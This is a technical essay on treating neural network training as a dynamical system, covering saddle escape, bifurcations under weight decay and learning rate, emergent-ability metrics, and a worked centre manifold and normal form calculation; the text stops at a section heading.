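# Reducing neural network training to a few slow variables: centre manifolds, normal forms and the prediction of circuits and goals

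## Neural network training as a dynamical system

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine which output it computes from each input. For example, the input might be the beginning of a sentence and the output a guess at the next word. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a collection of examples. Large language models have billions of weights, and a single training step can change all of them.

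A dynamical system consists of a state and a rule that turns the present state into the next one. In neural network training, the state is the list of all the weights. Mathematicians have studied dynamical systems since the nineteenth century, and much of their success has come from reduction, which means describing a system with fewer variables. Near a point where a system loses stability, a few variables often determine all the others and follow a simple equation. Several research groups have tried to apply this technique, or closely related ones, to neural network training, hoping to predict which computations a network is about to acquire, and when.

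### The rule of motion

The basic training method is gradient descent. Write w for the list of weights and L(w) for the loss. The gradient ∇L(w) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step goes the other way:

w → w − η ∇L(w)

The learning rate η is a small positive number that the engineer chooses. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers know the architecture, the data, the loss and the update rule exactly, and can record any weight at any step. They think a theory is hard to develop because enormous numbers of weights interact nonlinearly and nobody has found a simple description of the data.

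When η is very small, successive steps blend into a smooth curve that obeys a differential equation, the gradient flow:

dw/dt = −∇L(w)

One step of gradient descent then counts as η units of time. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) compares the flow to an overdamped marble, which slides down a landscape without building up momentum. Theorists like the flow because calculus applies to it directly and the loss can never rise along it. Real training differs from the flow partly because, at the step sizes engineers use, gradient descent sits at the boundary of stability, where individual steps can overshoot (Farid, 2026). Engineers also compute each gradient on a small random batch of examples, which adds noise, and they vary the learning rate over the run, so the update rule changes with time. An exact result about gradient flow therefore describes an idealised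 run, and whether it applies to a real one must be checked separately.

### Fixed points, saddles and plateaus

A fixed point is a state that the dynamics leave unchanged. For gradient descent, this is a point where the gradient is zero. Whether training settles there depends on how a small displacement δ from that point changes over successive steps. Close to the fixed point, the gradient is approximately Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. One step therefore turns δ into approximately (I − ηH)δ, where I is the identity matrix.

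The Hessian H is symmetric, so it has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions in weight space along which H multiplies a displacement by a number, the eigenvalue λ. This eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in that direction. Each training step multiplies a displacement along the eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, so the displacement shrinks if λ is between 0 and 2/η and grows if λ is negative. If λ exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots so far that the displacement grows and changes sign. If λ is zero, the displacement stays constant in the linear approximation, and higher-order terms determine whether it grows or shrinks. Mathematicians developed the centre manifold for this case, as the curved surface on which this part of the motion takes place.

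A landscape over a flat map shows how this works. Let the height at the point (x, y) be

L(x, y) = x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2

which is a worked example from Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*. Going east or west from the centre, along x, the ground rises. Going north or south, along y, it falls into two hollows, at y = 1 and y = −1, each a quarter of a unit lower than the centre. The gradient vanishes at the centre and at the bottom of each hollow. In the hollows the Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so both are stable. At the centre the eigenvalues are 1 and −1. The centre is a saddle: it attracts along x and repels along y.

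If the marble starts at x = 1, y = 0.001, gradient flow brings x close to zero within a few units of time, and the loss drops with it. The loss then hardly changes for a while, a stretch called a plateau. y takes 4.6 units of time to reach 0.1, by which point the loss has fallen by only 2 per cent of the total drop due to northward motion. Over the next 3 units, y reaches 0.9 and the loss falls by another 94 per cent of that total. The length of the plateau grows with the logarithm of 1/y at the start, so starting a thousand times closer to the x-axis adds 6.9 units to the plateau but leaves the fall at the end as quick as before.

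The loss barely changes on the plateau and then drops suddenly, but y grows exponentially at a steady rate the whole time, so someone tracking y could predict when the drop will come. Most of the interest in reduction comes from this difference between the loss and y.

Lee and colleagues proved that gradient descent from a random start, with a small enough constant step, has zero probability of converging to a saddle whose Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue. In the marble example, only starting points exactly on the x-axis lead to the centre, so a marble placed at random eventually leaves with probability one. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extended the theorem to fixed points that are not isolated. This extension matters for neural networks because many settings of the weights compute the same function and fixed points commonly form continuous families.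 Neither result limits how long the escape takes, so a saddle can still slow training for most of a run.

### Networks that theorists can solve exactly

The smallest network with a saddle of this sort has two weights in series. It multiplies its input by a and then by b, and its task is to multiply by some positive number s, so the loss is (s − ab)²/2. Every point on the curve ab = s is a minimum. The origin is a saddle, with eigenvalue s in the direction a = −b and −s in the direction a = b. Starting from small random weights, the difference between a and b shrinks while their sum grows in size, and soon the two are nearly equal. From then on a single quantity, the product u = ab, describes the state:

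du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The solution is an S-shaped curve that stays near zero at first, rises rapidly, and then levels off at s. Learning takes time proportional to 1/s, up to a logarithmic factor.

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) showed that much larger networks can split into independent copies of this small system. It studied linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinear function between the layers. The training data contain a set of modes, each of which pairs an input pattern with an output pattern and has a strength s. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and the starting weights line up with the modes, each mode has its own u and its own equation, and no mode affects another. A network with 100 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs has 11,000 weights but at most 10 modes to learn, so 10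 numbers describe its whole course of training.

The network learns strong modes first. With u starting at one millionth, a mode of strength 2 reaches half its final value after about 3.6 units of time and a mode of strength 1 after about 6.9. The loss falls in steps, with each plateau near a different saddle, a pattern researchers call saddle-to-saddle dynamics. The requirement that the starting weights line up is less restrictive than it sounds, because small random weights can align during training. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) describes an early phase in which they turn towards the modes before the modes gain much strength. After that, the network stays near each saddle for a time of order log(1/ρ), where ρ sets the size of the starting weights, and moves to the next saddle in a time that does not depend on ρ.

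It is less clear how much of this holds in ordinary networks. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) traces the study of plateaus back to work from 1995 on small networks whose hidden units were slow to specialise. Plateaus last longer in deeper networks. With three weights in series, the Hessian at the origin is zero in every direction, and three equal weights of size a grow only at the rate sa². For s = 1 and a start at 0.001, the plateau then lasts about 1,000 units of time, compared with about 7 for two weights. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists proofs of the full staircase for linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on particular data, and describes the whole course of training in deeper networks as an open problem.

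### Circuits, and why their timing matters

Interpretability researchers study how trained networks compute their outputs, and they describe their findings as circuits. A circuit is a part of a network whose weights together carry out an identifiable computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a portion of a graph whose elements jointly contribute to some behaviour. The graph's nodes are components of the network, or features that it represents internally, and the arrows show how information flows between them. The best-known example is the induction head, which works with a component in an earlier layer to find a previous occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it.

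Most research on circuits examines the finished model. There are several reasons to study when circuits form as well, and the most practical is safety testing. Barez and colleagues argue that if a capability can appear within a short stretch of training, tests on a half-trained model offer limited assurance about the final one. Internal changes sometimes come before the capability and could give warning of it. The survey by Barez and colleagues describes language models in which the circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau, before performance on those facts improved. It also covers grokking, where a network fits its training examples long before it can handle new ones, and the circuit that lets it handle new ones grows gradually in between.

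How a circuit should be interpreted also depends on when it formed in training. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of neurons that respond to a single class of image. Later work found that these neurons were left over from early training and could even harm performance, although they had once seemed a promising way to explain how networks classify. This would have been hard to tell from the final weights alone. Biderman and colleagues judge most interpretability work so far to be descriptive, and they want a science that can predict the course of training, then intervene in it, and eventually design it.

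### The hope, and two standards for judging it

It would help a great deal if the thousands or billions of weights in a growing circuit moved together, because one number could then track the circuit's strength, as u tracks a mode. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) expressed an early form of this hope in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They reasoned that if networks really are made of circuits, there almost has to be some way to understand learning through the dynamics of those circuits. They pointed to the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues, which learn by growing independent paths, one for each principal component of the data, and suggested that these paths "might be thought of as circuits".

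Olsson and colleagues offered this as a rough suggestion in a review of related work and did not test it. The idea is appealing because each path in a linear network has a strength, an equation that governs it and a time at which it is learned. But such a path only detects one pattern and emits another. An induction head has to combine the outputs of two components in different layers, and its behaviour depends on a nonlinear choice of which tokens to attend to. The linear case does not settle whether a circuit of that kind has its own variable like u.

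Two standards help in judging such reductions. A reduction is *interpretable* if a researcher can say which computation the network does more of as the reduced variable grows. It is *predictive* if it gives the time or outcome of an event using only information available before the event. The modes of Saxe and colleagues meet both standards in their restricted setting.

Interpretability researchers have built progress measures, which track a known circuit as it forms. These measures are interpretable by construction, but researchers usually derive them from the finished circuit and then apply them to copies of the network saved earlier in training. Barez and colleagues conclude that nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective in this way.

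Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider the opposite case in *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training*, asking whether networks with billions or trillions of weights obey laws in far fewer variables. They first show why a plausible variable can fail. Two copies of the two-weight network, one with weights 1 and 1 and the other with 2 and ½, produce the same output. If the target is 2, the first network's output begins to rise at a rate of 2 and the second's at 4.25. The product u therefore does not determine how it will change unless something else is known, such as that the weights are nearly equal. A valid reduction must be closed, meaning that the present values of the reduced variables determine how they change next.

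Wang and colleagues then found a closed set of fifteen variables for a nonlinear network with 240 hidden units and 720 weights, trained on three examples. The variables are averages over groups of hidden units, such as the average product of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, and they obey exact equations that involve only each other. When solved from their starting values alone, these equations matched the full network's outputs to about one part in ten trillion, over a short stretch of training in which no hidden unit switched on or off for any of the examples. The averages do not identify the computation the network performs, and they determine its output only on the three training examples. Wang and colleagues proved that a smooth exact reduction of a comparable network needs at least two variables for every three weights to recover its output on every possible input, or at least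 480 variables for 720 weights.

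## Deciding what changes stability and what drives the change

Centre manifold theory applies at a bifurcation, a qualitative change in a system's fixed points or orbits as a control parameter crosses a critical value. Someone sets the control parameter from outside, or it drifts slowly while the state evolves. If someone presses the ends of a plastic ruler together, the control parameter is the force and the state is how far the ruler bows sideways. The straight ruler is stable until the force passes a critical value, after which the ruler bows to one side or the other.

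Training has no obvious counterpart to the force. The state is the list of weights, and in gradient flow nothing else changes during the run. Papers that report a bifurcation in training therefore differ in what they take as the state and what they take as the control parameter. There are five main usages:

| Usage | State | Control parameter | What a reduction could predict | Later case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
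| Change between runs | Weights at the end of training | A setting, such as weight decay or the amount of data | The critical setting, and what the network stops learning there | Delayed generalisation; heads that copy |
| Drift within a run | Weights | A slowly changing quantity, such as sharpness | When oscillations start and how large they grow | Learning rates beyond the stability limit |
| Saddle escape | Weights | None | The order of the drops and the length of the plateaus | Networks with interchangeable units |
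| Activity bifurcation | Activity of a recurrent network | A combination of its weights | Which tasks improve or get worse near the event | Recurrent networks |
| Probe bifurcation | Cluster centres in a model fitted to the activations | Narrowness of the clusters, relative to the spread of the activations | When the clusters first separate | Formation of features |

Many of these papers use the physicists' term "phase transition". *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) explains that, strictly, a phase transition exists only in the limit of a very large system, and that in a finite system the same curves are steep but smooth. But a bifurcation can occur even in a network with two weights.

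### Settings that change where training ends

Weight decay is a setting that pulls every weight towards zero. For the two-weight network, which has to learn to multiply by s, it adds (β/2)(a² + b²) to the loss, where β is the strength of the decay. The eigenvalues at the origin become β − s and β + s. If β is larger than s, the origin is stable and training ends with a network that always outputs zero. If β is smaller than s, the origin is a saddle and training ends at one of two states, with both weights positive or both negative and ab = s − β. This change is a pitchfork. A single run doesn't show it, so someone has to train networks at many values of β and compare where they end.

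The product ab grows continuously from zero as β falls below s, but adding a third weight in series makes the change abrupt. With s = 1, a stable state with a nonzero product then exists only for β below about 0.47. As β rises to that value, the product of the three weights shrinks to ¼. The stable state then meets an unstable one and both vanish, which is called a fold, and the product drops to zero. *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2022) proved more generally that the transition is continuous in networks with one hidden layer and abrupt in networks with more. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) found a separate critical strength for each mode in deep linear networks, so modes appear one after another as the decay weakens, starting with the strongest.

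In *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, Ersoy, Licha and Wiesner (2025) looked for such transitions in a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits. They trained it without weight decay, then raised the decay in small steps, retraining to convergence each time. The error jumped at five main points, and at each one the network lost or regained the ability to recognise particular digits.

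The control parameter can also be the amount of data. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a small network that represents six features in two hidden dimensions, where its weights tend to form regular polygons. They treated a probability distribution over weights, given n training examples, as the state. This distribution favours regions where nL + λ log n is small, L being the loss and λ a measure of complexity. The pentagon has a higher loss than the hexagon (0.069 against 0.048) but a lower complexity (7 against 8.5), so the distribution favours the pentagon when n is small and the hexagon when n is large. During ordinary training of the same network, the loss also plateaus and drops suddenly. Chen and colleagues conjecture that a transition in n underlies each of these drops, but they distinguish the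 two kinds of event, and only the transition in n has a control parameter.

### Quantities that drift within a run

At the balanced minimum of the two-weight network without decay, the sharpness is 2s, so gradient descent is stable there only if the learning rate η is below 1/s. An engineer who raises η from run to run will find this critical value. *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020) also treats the learning rate as an external parameter, with a critical value of 2 divided by the initial curvature.

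In larger networks, the sharpness can reach the same limit within a single run, without the engineer changing anything. Farid reviews experiments in which it rises until it reaches 2/η and then hovers there, a regime known as the edge of stability. Sharpness is an unusual control parameter because it depends on the weights, which are also the state. Treating it as external makes sense only while it changes slowly compared with the oscillations it causes.

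Other quantities can also drift across a critical value. *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (2026) derives one for an offset that weight decay introduces. In fully connected networks with enough decay, the offset crossed this value during training and the sharpness settled far below its usual limit. In convolutional networks, the offset stayed below the critical value throughout training.

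### Bifurcations outside the weight dynamics

A recurrent network has a second dynamical system besides training, because its activity at one moment determines its activity at the next. Take a single unit whose activity h becomes tanh(wh) at each step, where tanh is an S-shaped function with slope 1 at zero. For w between 0 and 1, the activity dies out. For w above 1, it settles at one of two nonzero values. Training may move w from 0.9 to 1.1, and the activity then undergoes a pitchfork bifurcation even though w changes smoothly. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (Hazelden and Shea-Brown, 2026) reports a sharp drop in the loss near such a pitchfork in a trained network.

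The probe bifurcation is further removed from the network's training because it is a change in the stability of a statistical model fitted to the network's activations. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, models the activations as a mixture of round clusters of equal width. If the clusters are wide, the stable fit puts all their centres at the same point. Once the clusters' variance falls below the largest variance of the activations in any direction, the centres separate in a pitchfork bifurcation. The network would train in the same way without the model. The crossing may still be a useful signal of structure in the activations, but linking it to the network's abilities needs separate evidence. In one of Yang's runs, the crossing came within about 40 training steps, thousands of steps before accuracy on new examples began to improve.

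### Four tests

A sudden drop in the loss fits several of these usages. The two-weight network produces one by leaving the saddle at the origin, which is unstable throughout training, so nothing bifurcates. Hazelden and Shea-Brown saw one near a bifurcation of the network's activity. A bifurcation need not cause a sudden drop, since the pitchfork at β = s changes the final loss continuously and crossing the sharpness limit can make the loss rise. Farid calls a loss spike a bifurcation only when some parameter demonstrably passes a stability limit, and the same rule seems right for drops. More than one usage can apply at once, since a recurrent network's weights could be leaving a saddle while its activity bifurcates.

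**Rerunning training at other settings** can show whether a setting changes where training ends. If it does, the end state plotted against the setting has a kink or a jump at a critical value. With a saddle escape, changing the setting only makes the escape happen earlier or later. Ersoy and colleagues found their five transitions at the same places from three different starting minima, and again at a learning rate ten times as high. They stopped each run after five epochs (passes through the data) without progress, so they could have mistaken a long plateau for an end state. The agreement between learning rates makes this less likely.

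**The test is whether an eigenvalue crosses the stability limit.** This requires following one fixed point as the control parameter changes and checking the eigenvalues there. Watching the curvature along the path of training is not enough, because it can change sign even when the landscape stays the same. In the unchanging marble landscape of the previous section, the north-south curvature changes sign at y ≈ 0.58, on the way from the centre to the northern hollow.

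The relevant matrix also depends on the usage. For the weights it is the Hessian of the loss, for a recurrent network the derivative of its activity map, and for the probe the Hessian of its own fit. Ersoy and colleagues reported that one of the Hessian eigenvalues they tracked fell below zero near their fourth transition. They computed it for the error without weight decay, which adds a positive amount to every eigenvalue, so a negative value is necessary but not sufficient for an eigenvalue of the full loss's Hessian to cross zero.

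**Hysteresis can indicate a fold.** Near a fold, the end state can depend on whether the setting was raised or lowered to its current value. In the three-weight network, raising β past 0.47 destroys the nonzero state. Lowering β again does not return the network to that state, because the origin is stable for every positive β.

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, ran this test on a linear network with 170 weights and two features to learn. Starting from random weights, the network learned both features in about 10 epochs. At the same settings, it took about 5,500 epochs when it started from weights that had kept only one feature after training under stronger decay, and more than 10,000 when it started from weights that had kept neither. The noise in training eventually pushed the network over the barrier between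 the states. This is good evidence that stable states coexist, but weaker evidence about grokking, because Ersoy and Wiesner deliberately started the slow runs in the states where the network got stuck, and the run from random weights never got stuck. Finding no hysteresis would not rule out a bifurcation, because the pitchforks described here show none.

**Varying the initial scale.** Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateau before a saddle escape, as the previous section showed, but don't change the critical values of β and η. A drop that comes later when the starting weights are smaller therefore points to a saddle escape. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) note in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* that the same architecture can learn in stages from one initialisation and smoothly from another. Some plateaus instead come from what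 Farid calls a ghost. Just past a fold, the state still slows down near where the two fixed points vanished. The length of that plateau depends mainly on how far the control parameter is past the fold, and much less on the starting weights.

### Jumps that come from the metric

All these tests assume that something in the network changed quickly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many reported jumps came from how the answers were scored. Suppose an answer has five tokens (words or pieces of words), the model gets each one right with probability p, and only perfect answers count. The score is then roughly p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent.

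*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* reports that more than 92 per cent of the claimed sudden abilities in a large benchmark collection appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. Some of the jumps disappeared when the same outputs were rescored with a metric that gives partial credit. The evidence compares models of different sizes, not successive stages of one run, but the same arithmetic applies to a test score during training.

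Later work has confirmed part of this and limited the rest. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) survey the evidence in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. An analysis of two collections of 1,186 and 4,569 models found no sharp transition with size on any of twelve benchmarks. Du and colleagues, however, still saw jumps on two exam benchmarks when they scored the probability that models gave to the right answer. Gu and colleagues mixed synthetic biographies into web text and found abrupt transitions in the validation loss, both as the model grew and as the share of biographies rose. Their result fits the first usage above, since the experimenter varies both quantities between runs.

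Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, complicated both positions by training many copies of each model from different random seeds. On an addition task, the copies split into a group that could handle longer numbers than they had trained on and a group that could not. The split remained when they measured the loss on each token instead of exact answers. The chance of a copy succeeding changed gradually with model size. Two groups would form if stable states coexisted, or if only some of the copies had left a saddle by the time training stopped, and the experiment does not distinguish these explanations.

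A smooth loss curve can also hide sudden changes. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) divided the loss among groups of similar examples and found breakthroughs on individual groups that averaging had smoothed out of the total loss.

Researchers usually answer the metric objection by measuring something continuous inside the network. In the toy model of Chen and colleagues, an estimate of the complexity λ jumps upward each time the loss drops. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures shift at the same time. Such results are hard to attribute to a threshold in the score. The same method can also provide evidence against a sudden internal change. In grokking, for example, it shows that the circuit grows gradually. Barez and colleagues conclude that metrics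 explain some jumps but not all, and that we do not yet know which changes in behaviour reflect a change of mechanism.

A confirmed internal jump is not enough to identify a control parameter, or to show that there is one. For example, the product ab is a continuous internal measure, and it rises steeply during an ordinary saddle escape. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argue that no performance curve, smooth or abrupt, can show that an ability is emergent. Their criterion, which Berti and colleagues adopt, asks for a description of the network in fewer variables that predicts its behaviour without reference to the individual weights.

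## Computing a centre manifold and its normal form

Near a bifurcation, a system can be reduced to fewer variables by a standard calculation. The system behaves like a marble in a long valley with steep sides and an almost level floor. A marble that starts on one side rolls quickly down to the floor and then creeps along it. From then on, its position along the valley determines its position in every other direction. The centre manifold is roughly the valley floor. The first step is to calculate the floor's shape, and the second is to derive the equation for the slow motion along it. The shape matters because a marble on a curved floor can move quite differently from one on a straight line through the same point.

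### The theorem and its conditions

The calculation starts at a fixed point where at least one eigenvalue of the linearised motion has zero real part. Mathematicians call these eigenvalues and their directions critical. In gradient flow, the linearised motion is −H times the displacement, where H is the Hessian of the loss, so the loss has no curvature in a critical direction.

The centre manifold theorem, as stated in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Centre manifold*, guarantees that a smooth surface passes through the fixed point and is tangent to the critical directions there. The surface has one dimension for each critical eigenvalue, so for a network with a million weights and one critical eigenvalue, it is a curve. A state that starts on the surface stays on it as long as it remains near the fixed point.

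A second result, the reduction principle, explains why this surface is enough. Near the fixed point, the full system is topologically equivalent to a simpler one in which the slow variables follow their own equation on the surface and all the others grow or decay exponentially. This means that a continuous change of coordinates, with a continuous inverse, turns the paths of one system into the paths of the other. The change of coordinates preserves the number of fixed points and their stability, but it can stretch distances.

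Both results need smooth equations. If the equations have k continuous derivatives, so does the surface, but the neighbourhood in which this holds may shrink as k grows. A network of ReLU units, which output zero until their input becomes positive, has kinks in its loss where a unit switches on, so the results apply only away from the kinks. Both results hold only locally, and neither gives the size of the neighbourhood.

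The theorem allows some of the other directions to repel, but then most states near the fixed point soon leave along those directions, and the reduced equation describes very few of those states. The reduction is most useful when all the other directions attract. In that case, if the fixed point is asymptotically stable in the reduced equation, it is asymptotically stable in the full system too. The University of British Columbia's *MATH 552 (2023W1) Lecture 25* (2023) adds that any path that stays near the fixed point for all later times approaches the surface.

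An ordinary saddle has no critical direction, so it has no centre manifold to compute. In the two-weight network, the origin has a critical direction only when the weight decay strength β equals s. Reductions of saddle escape therefore need a different justification, even when they look similar to centre manifold reductions.

The surface need not be unique. Caltech's *CDS140a Nonlinear Systems* (2011) gives the example dx/dt = −x³, dy/dt = −y + x². The power series for the surface is y = x² + 2x⁴ + 8x⁶ + …, and its coefficients grow so fast that it diverges for every x other than zero. Infinitely many surfaces satisfy the conditions, and they differ by multiples of exp(−1/(2x²)). This quantity is about 2 × 10⁻²² at x = 0.1 and contributes nothing to a power series around zero. The ambiguity does not matter in practice because the equations on the different surfaces are equivalent near the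 fixed point. The first few terms of a divergent series can still be accurate when x is small.

### The calculation step by step

1. Find the fixed point and the critical value of the control parameter, and shift the coordinates so that both are zero.
2. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the linearised motion. Use the critical eigenvectors as axes for the slow variables x and the rest as axes for the fast variables y.
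3. Treat the control parameter μ as an extra variable that never changes, with dμ/dt = 0. Without this step the theorem covers only the critical value itself. With it, the surface extends to nearby values of μ, and a product such as μx counts as a second-order term.
4. Write the fast variables as a power series in x and μ. For a fixed point that stays at zero, the series starts with quadratic terms, because the surface is tangent to the slow directions.
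5. Compute dy/dt twice, once from the series by the chain rule and once from the original equation for y. The two must agree, so match the coefficients of each power.
6. Substitute the series into the equation for dx/dt, which then contains only x and μ.
7. Change variables and rescale time to remove terms that do not affect the type of bifurcation. What remains is the normal form.

The UBC lecture recommends writing out step 6 with unknown coefficients before solving for any of them, to see which ones matter. Often one coefficient is enough. For a single slow direction in a large network, finding the leading term of the series means solving one linear system with about as many unknowns as the network has weights.

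### A worked example

Consider a loss with two weights, x and y, and a control parameter m:

L = −mx²/2 + y²/2 − x²y + x⁴/4 + x⁶/6

Gradient flow gives

dx/dt = mx + 2xy − x³ − x⁵

dy/dt = −y + x²

The origin is a fixed point for every m. Near it, disturbances grow at rate m along x and decay at rate 1 along y. At m = 0 the x direction becomes critical, and the variables are already in the form that step 2 requires.

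Although y decays quickly, setting it to zero can give the wrong reduced equation. Here, it reduces the first equation to dx/dt = mx − x³, to cubic order. For negative m, the only fixed point of this equation is x = 0. For positive m, the state settles near √m or −√m. The equation therefore predicts that the size of x grows gradually from zero as m increases, reaching about 0.1 at m = 0.01.

The mistake is that y does not decay to zero unless x does. The term x² in the second equation keeps pushing it up. To find where it goes, write

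y = ax² + bmx² + cx⁴ + …

The loss is the same for x and −x, so odd powers of x do not appear. By the chain rule, dy/dt is 2ax times dx/dt to leading order, which is 2amx² + 2a(2a − 1)x⁴. The second equation of motion gives dy/dt = (1 − a)x² − bmx² − cx⁴. Matching the x² terms gives a = 1. The other two matches then give b = −2 and c = −2, so the surface is

y = x² − 2mx² − 2x⁴ + …

Substituting this into the first equation gives the motion along the surface:

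dx/dt = mx + x³ − 4mx³ − 5x⁵ + …

The cubic coefficient is now +1 instead of −1, so at m = 0 a small x grows rather than shrinks, and there is no stable state nearby.

The leading term y = x² is enough to find where it ends up. Putting it into the first equation gives

dx/dt = mx + x³ − x⁵

This equation has the correct cubic term but the wrong speed at fifth order. Its fixed points are still exact at any distance from the origin, because dy/dt = 0 requires y = x². Apart from x = 0, they satisfy x² = (1 ± √(1 + 4m))/2, and the plus sign gives the stable ones. At m = 0 the state jumps to x = 1 or x = −1. At m = 0.01 it settles at about 1.005 or −1.005, ten times as far from the origin as the shortcut predicted.

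Suppose m rises slowly from −1. The state stays at zero until m reaches 0 and then jumps to the outer branch. If m then falls, the state stays on the outer branch past m = 0 until m = −1/4, where the stable and unstable fixed points meet at |x| ≈ 0.71 in a fold, and then it drops to zero. The system therefore shows hysteresis for m between −1/4 and 0. For m between −3/16 and 0, the state at zero is stable even though the outer states have a lower loss.

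The loss landscape at m = 0 shows why the shortcut failed. Along the line y = 0, the loss is x⁴/4 + x⁶/6, which rises in both directions from x = 0. Along the curve y = x², it is −x⁴/4 + x⁶/6, which falls until x reaches 1 or −1, so the marble can roll downhill, but only if it moves in y as well as x.

This also explains the difference between −x⁵ and −5x⁵. When the marble moves along a curve of slope 2x, its speed in the x direction is smaller by a factor of 1 + 4x² than we would calculate from the loss along the curve alone. The centre manifold calculation correctly predicts that the change is abrupt, but the theorem is local, and a few terms of the series are unreliable far from the origin. Using x³ − 5x⁵ to find the landing point would give x ≈ 0.45, less than half the true value.

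### Which way the error goes

The same algebra works with many fast directions. Suppose a symmetry makes the loss even in the slow variable. Let q be the fourth derivative of the loss along the slow direction, λₖ the curvature in fast direction k, and cₖ the mixed third derivative, taken twice along the slow direction and once along k. Once the fast variables have adjusted, the effective fourth derivative is

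q − 3 Σ cₖ²/λₖ

The change is gradual if the value is positive and abrupt if it is negative. In the example, q = 6, c = −2 and λ = 1, so the value is −6 and the change is abrupt.

If all the fast directions attract, every λₖ is positive and the correction can only lower q. In gradient flow, discarding the fast directions can therefore make an abrupt transition look gradual, but not the reverse. The correction is a sum over all the fast directions, so many small couplings could add up in a network with millions of them. Each term is divided by its direction's curvature, so directions only slightly faster than the slow one get more weight.

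If a system does not follow a gradient, setting the fast variables to zero can make a stable point look unstable or an unstable point look stable. In the UBC lecture's example, dx/dt = x³ − xy and dy/dt = −y + 2x², setting y to zero gives dx/dt = x³, which makes the origin look unstable. But the centre manifold is y = 2x² to leading order, so the motion on it is dx/dt = −x³ to leading order and the origin is stable.

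There are cases where the shortcut is safe. In the two-weight network with weight decay, swapping a and b leaves the loss unchanged, so if the two weights start equal they remain equal. The surface is then the straight line a = b. Writing c for the common value, the motion along it is exactly

dc/dt = (s − β)c − c³

This is the gradual pitchfork at β = s.

### The standard equations

When one eigenvalue is critical and one control parameter varies, step 6 leaves a single equation dx/dt = f(x, μ). At the critical point, both f and its slope in x are zero, so the next few derivatives determine the type of bifurcation. The University of Manchester's *Classifications of bifurcations* gives the conditions for the first three types below. Subscripts denote derivatives, so fₓμ is f differentiated once in x and once in μ. The fourth type, the flip, occurs only when the state changes in discrete steps.

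| Type | Conditions at the critical point | Normal form | When to expect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | fμ ≠ 0, fₓₓ ≠ 0 | dx/dt = μ − x² | No special structure |
| Transcritical | fμ = 0, fₓₓ ≠ 0, fₓμ ≠ 0 | dx/dt = μx − x² | A fixed point persists on both sides |
| Pitchfork | fμ = 0, fₓₓ = 0, fₓμ ≠ 0, fₓₓₓ ≠ 0 | dx/dt = μx − x³ or μx + x³ | The system has a reflection symmetry |
| Flip | The map has slope −1, with a nonzero cubic coefficient | x → −(1 + μ)x ± x³ | Finite steps overshoot |

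In the fold's normal form, the stable and unstable states exist only for positive μ. In a transcritical bifurcation, two states cross and exchange stability. In a supercritical pitchfork, where the cubic term is −x³, two stable states branch off gradually. If the term is +x³, the pitchfork is subcritical, and the new branches are unstable and exist on the other side of the critical value, so the state leaves zero abruptly. The normal form cannot show where the state then settles. In the worked example, which is subcritical, a fifth-order term determines this.

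The fold is the bifurcation to expect when nothing is known about a system. *Introduction to bifurcation theory* (Crawford, 1991) defines a bifurcation as generic if it still occurs after a slight change to the equations. The fold is generic, but the transcritical and pitchfork bifurcations generally are not, unless some structure in the system preserves them. If we add 0.01 to the supercritical pitchfork equation, the state follows one branch smoothly through μ = 0, and the other stable branch appears in a fold at μ ≈ 0.088. If we subtract 0.01 from the transcritical equation, two folds replace the original bifurcation, at μ = −0.2 and μ = 0.2.

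A transcritical bifurcation requires a fixed point that no allowed change removes. A pitchfork requires a symmetry, usually that f changes sign when x does, so that a fixed point at x implies another at −x whenever x is not zero. UBC's *MATH 552 (2023W1) Lecture 17* (2023) explains that a symmetry built into a model can change which bifurcations are generic. Neural networks have many such symmetries. In the two-weight network, reversing the signs of both weights leaves their product unchanged, and this symmetry preserves the pitchfork.

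The type of bifurcation can also depend on the variable. If we track the product u = c² instead of the weight c, the equation becomes du/dt = 2(s − β)u − 2u², which has the transcritical form. Since c and −c give the same u, the two branches of the pitchfork merge into one. A researcher who measures only what the network computes would therefore be right to call the event transcritical, while one who examines its weights would be right to call it a pitchfork.

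### When training can cycle

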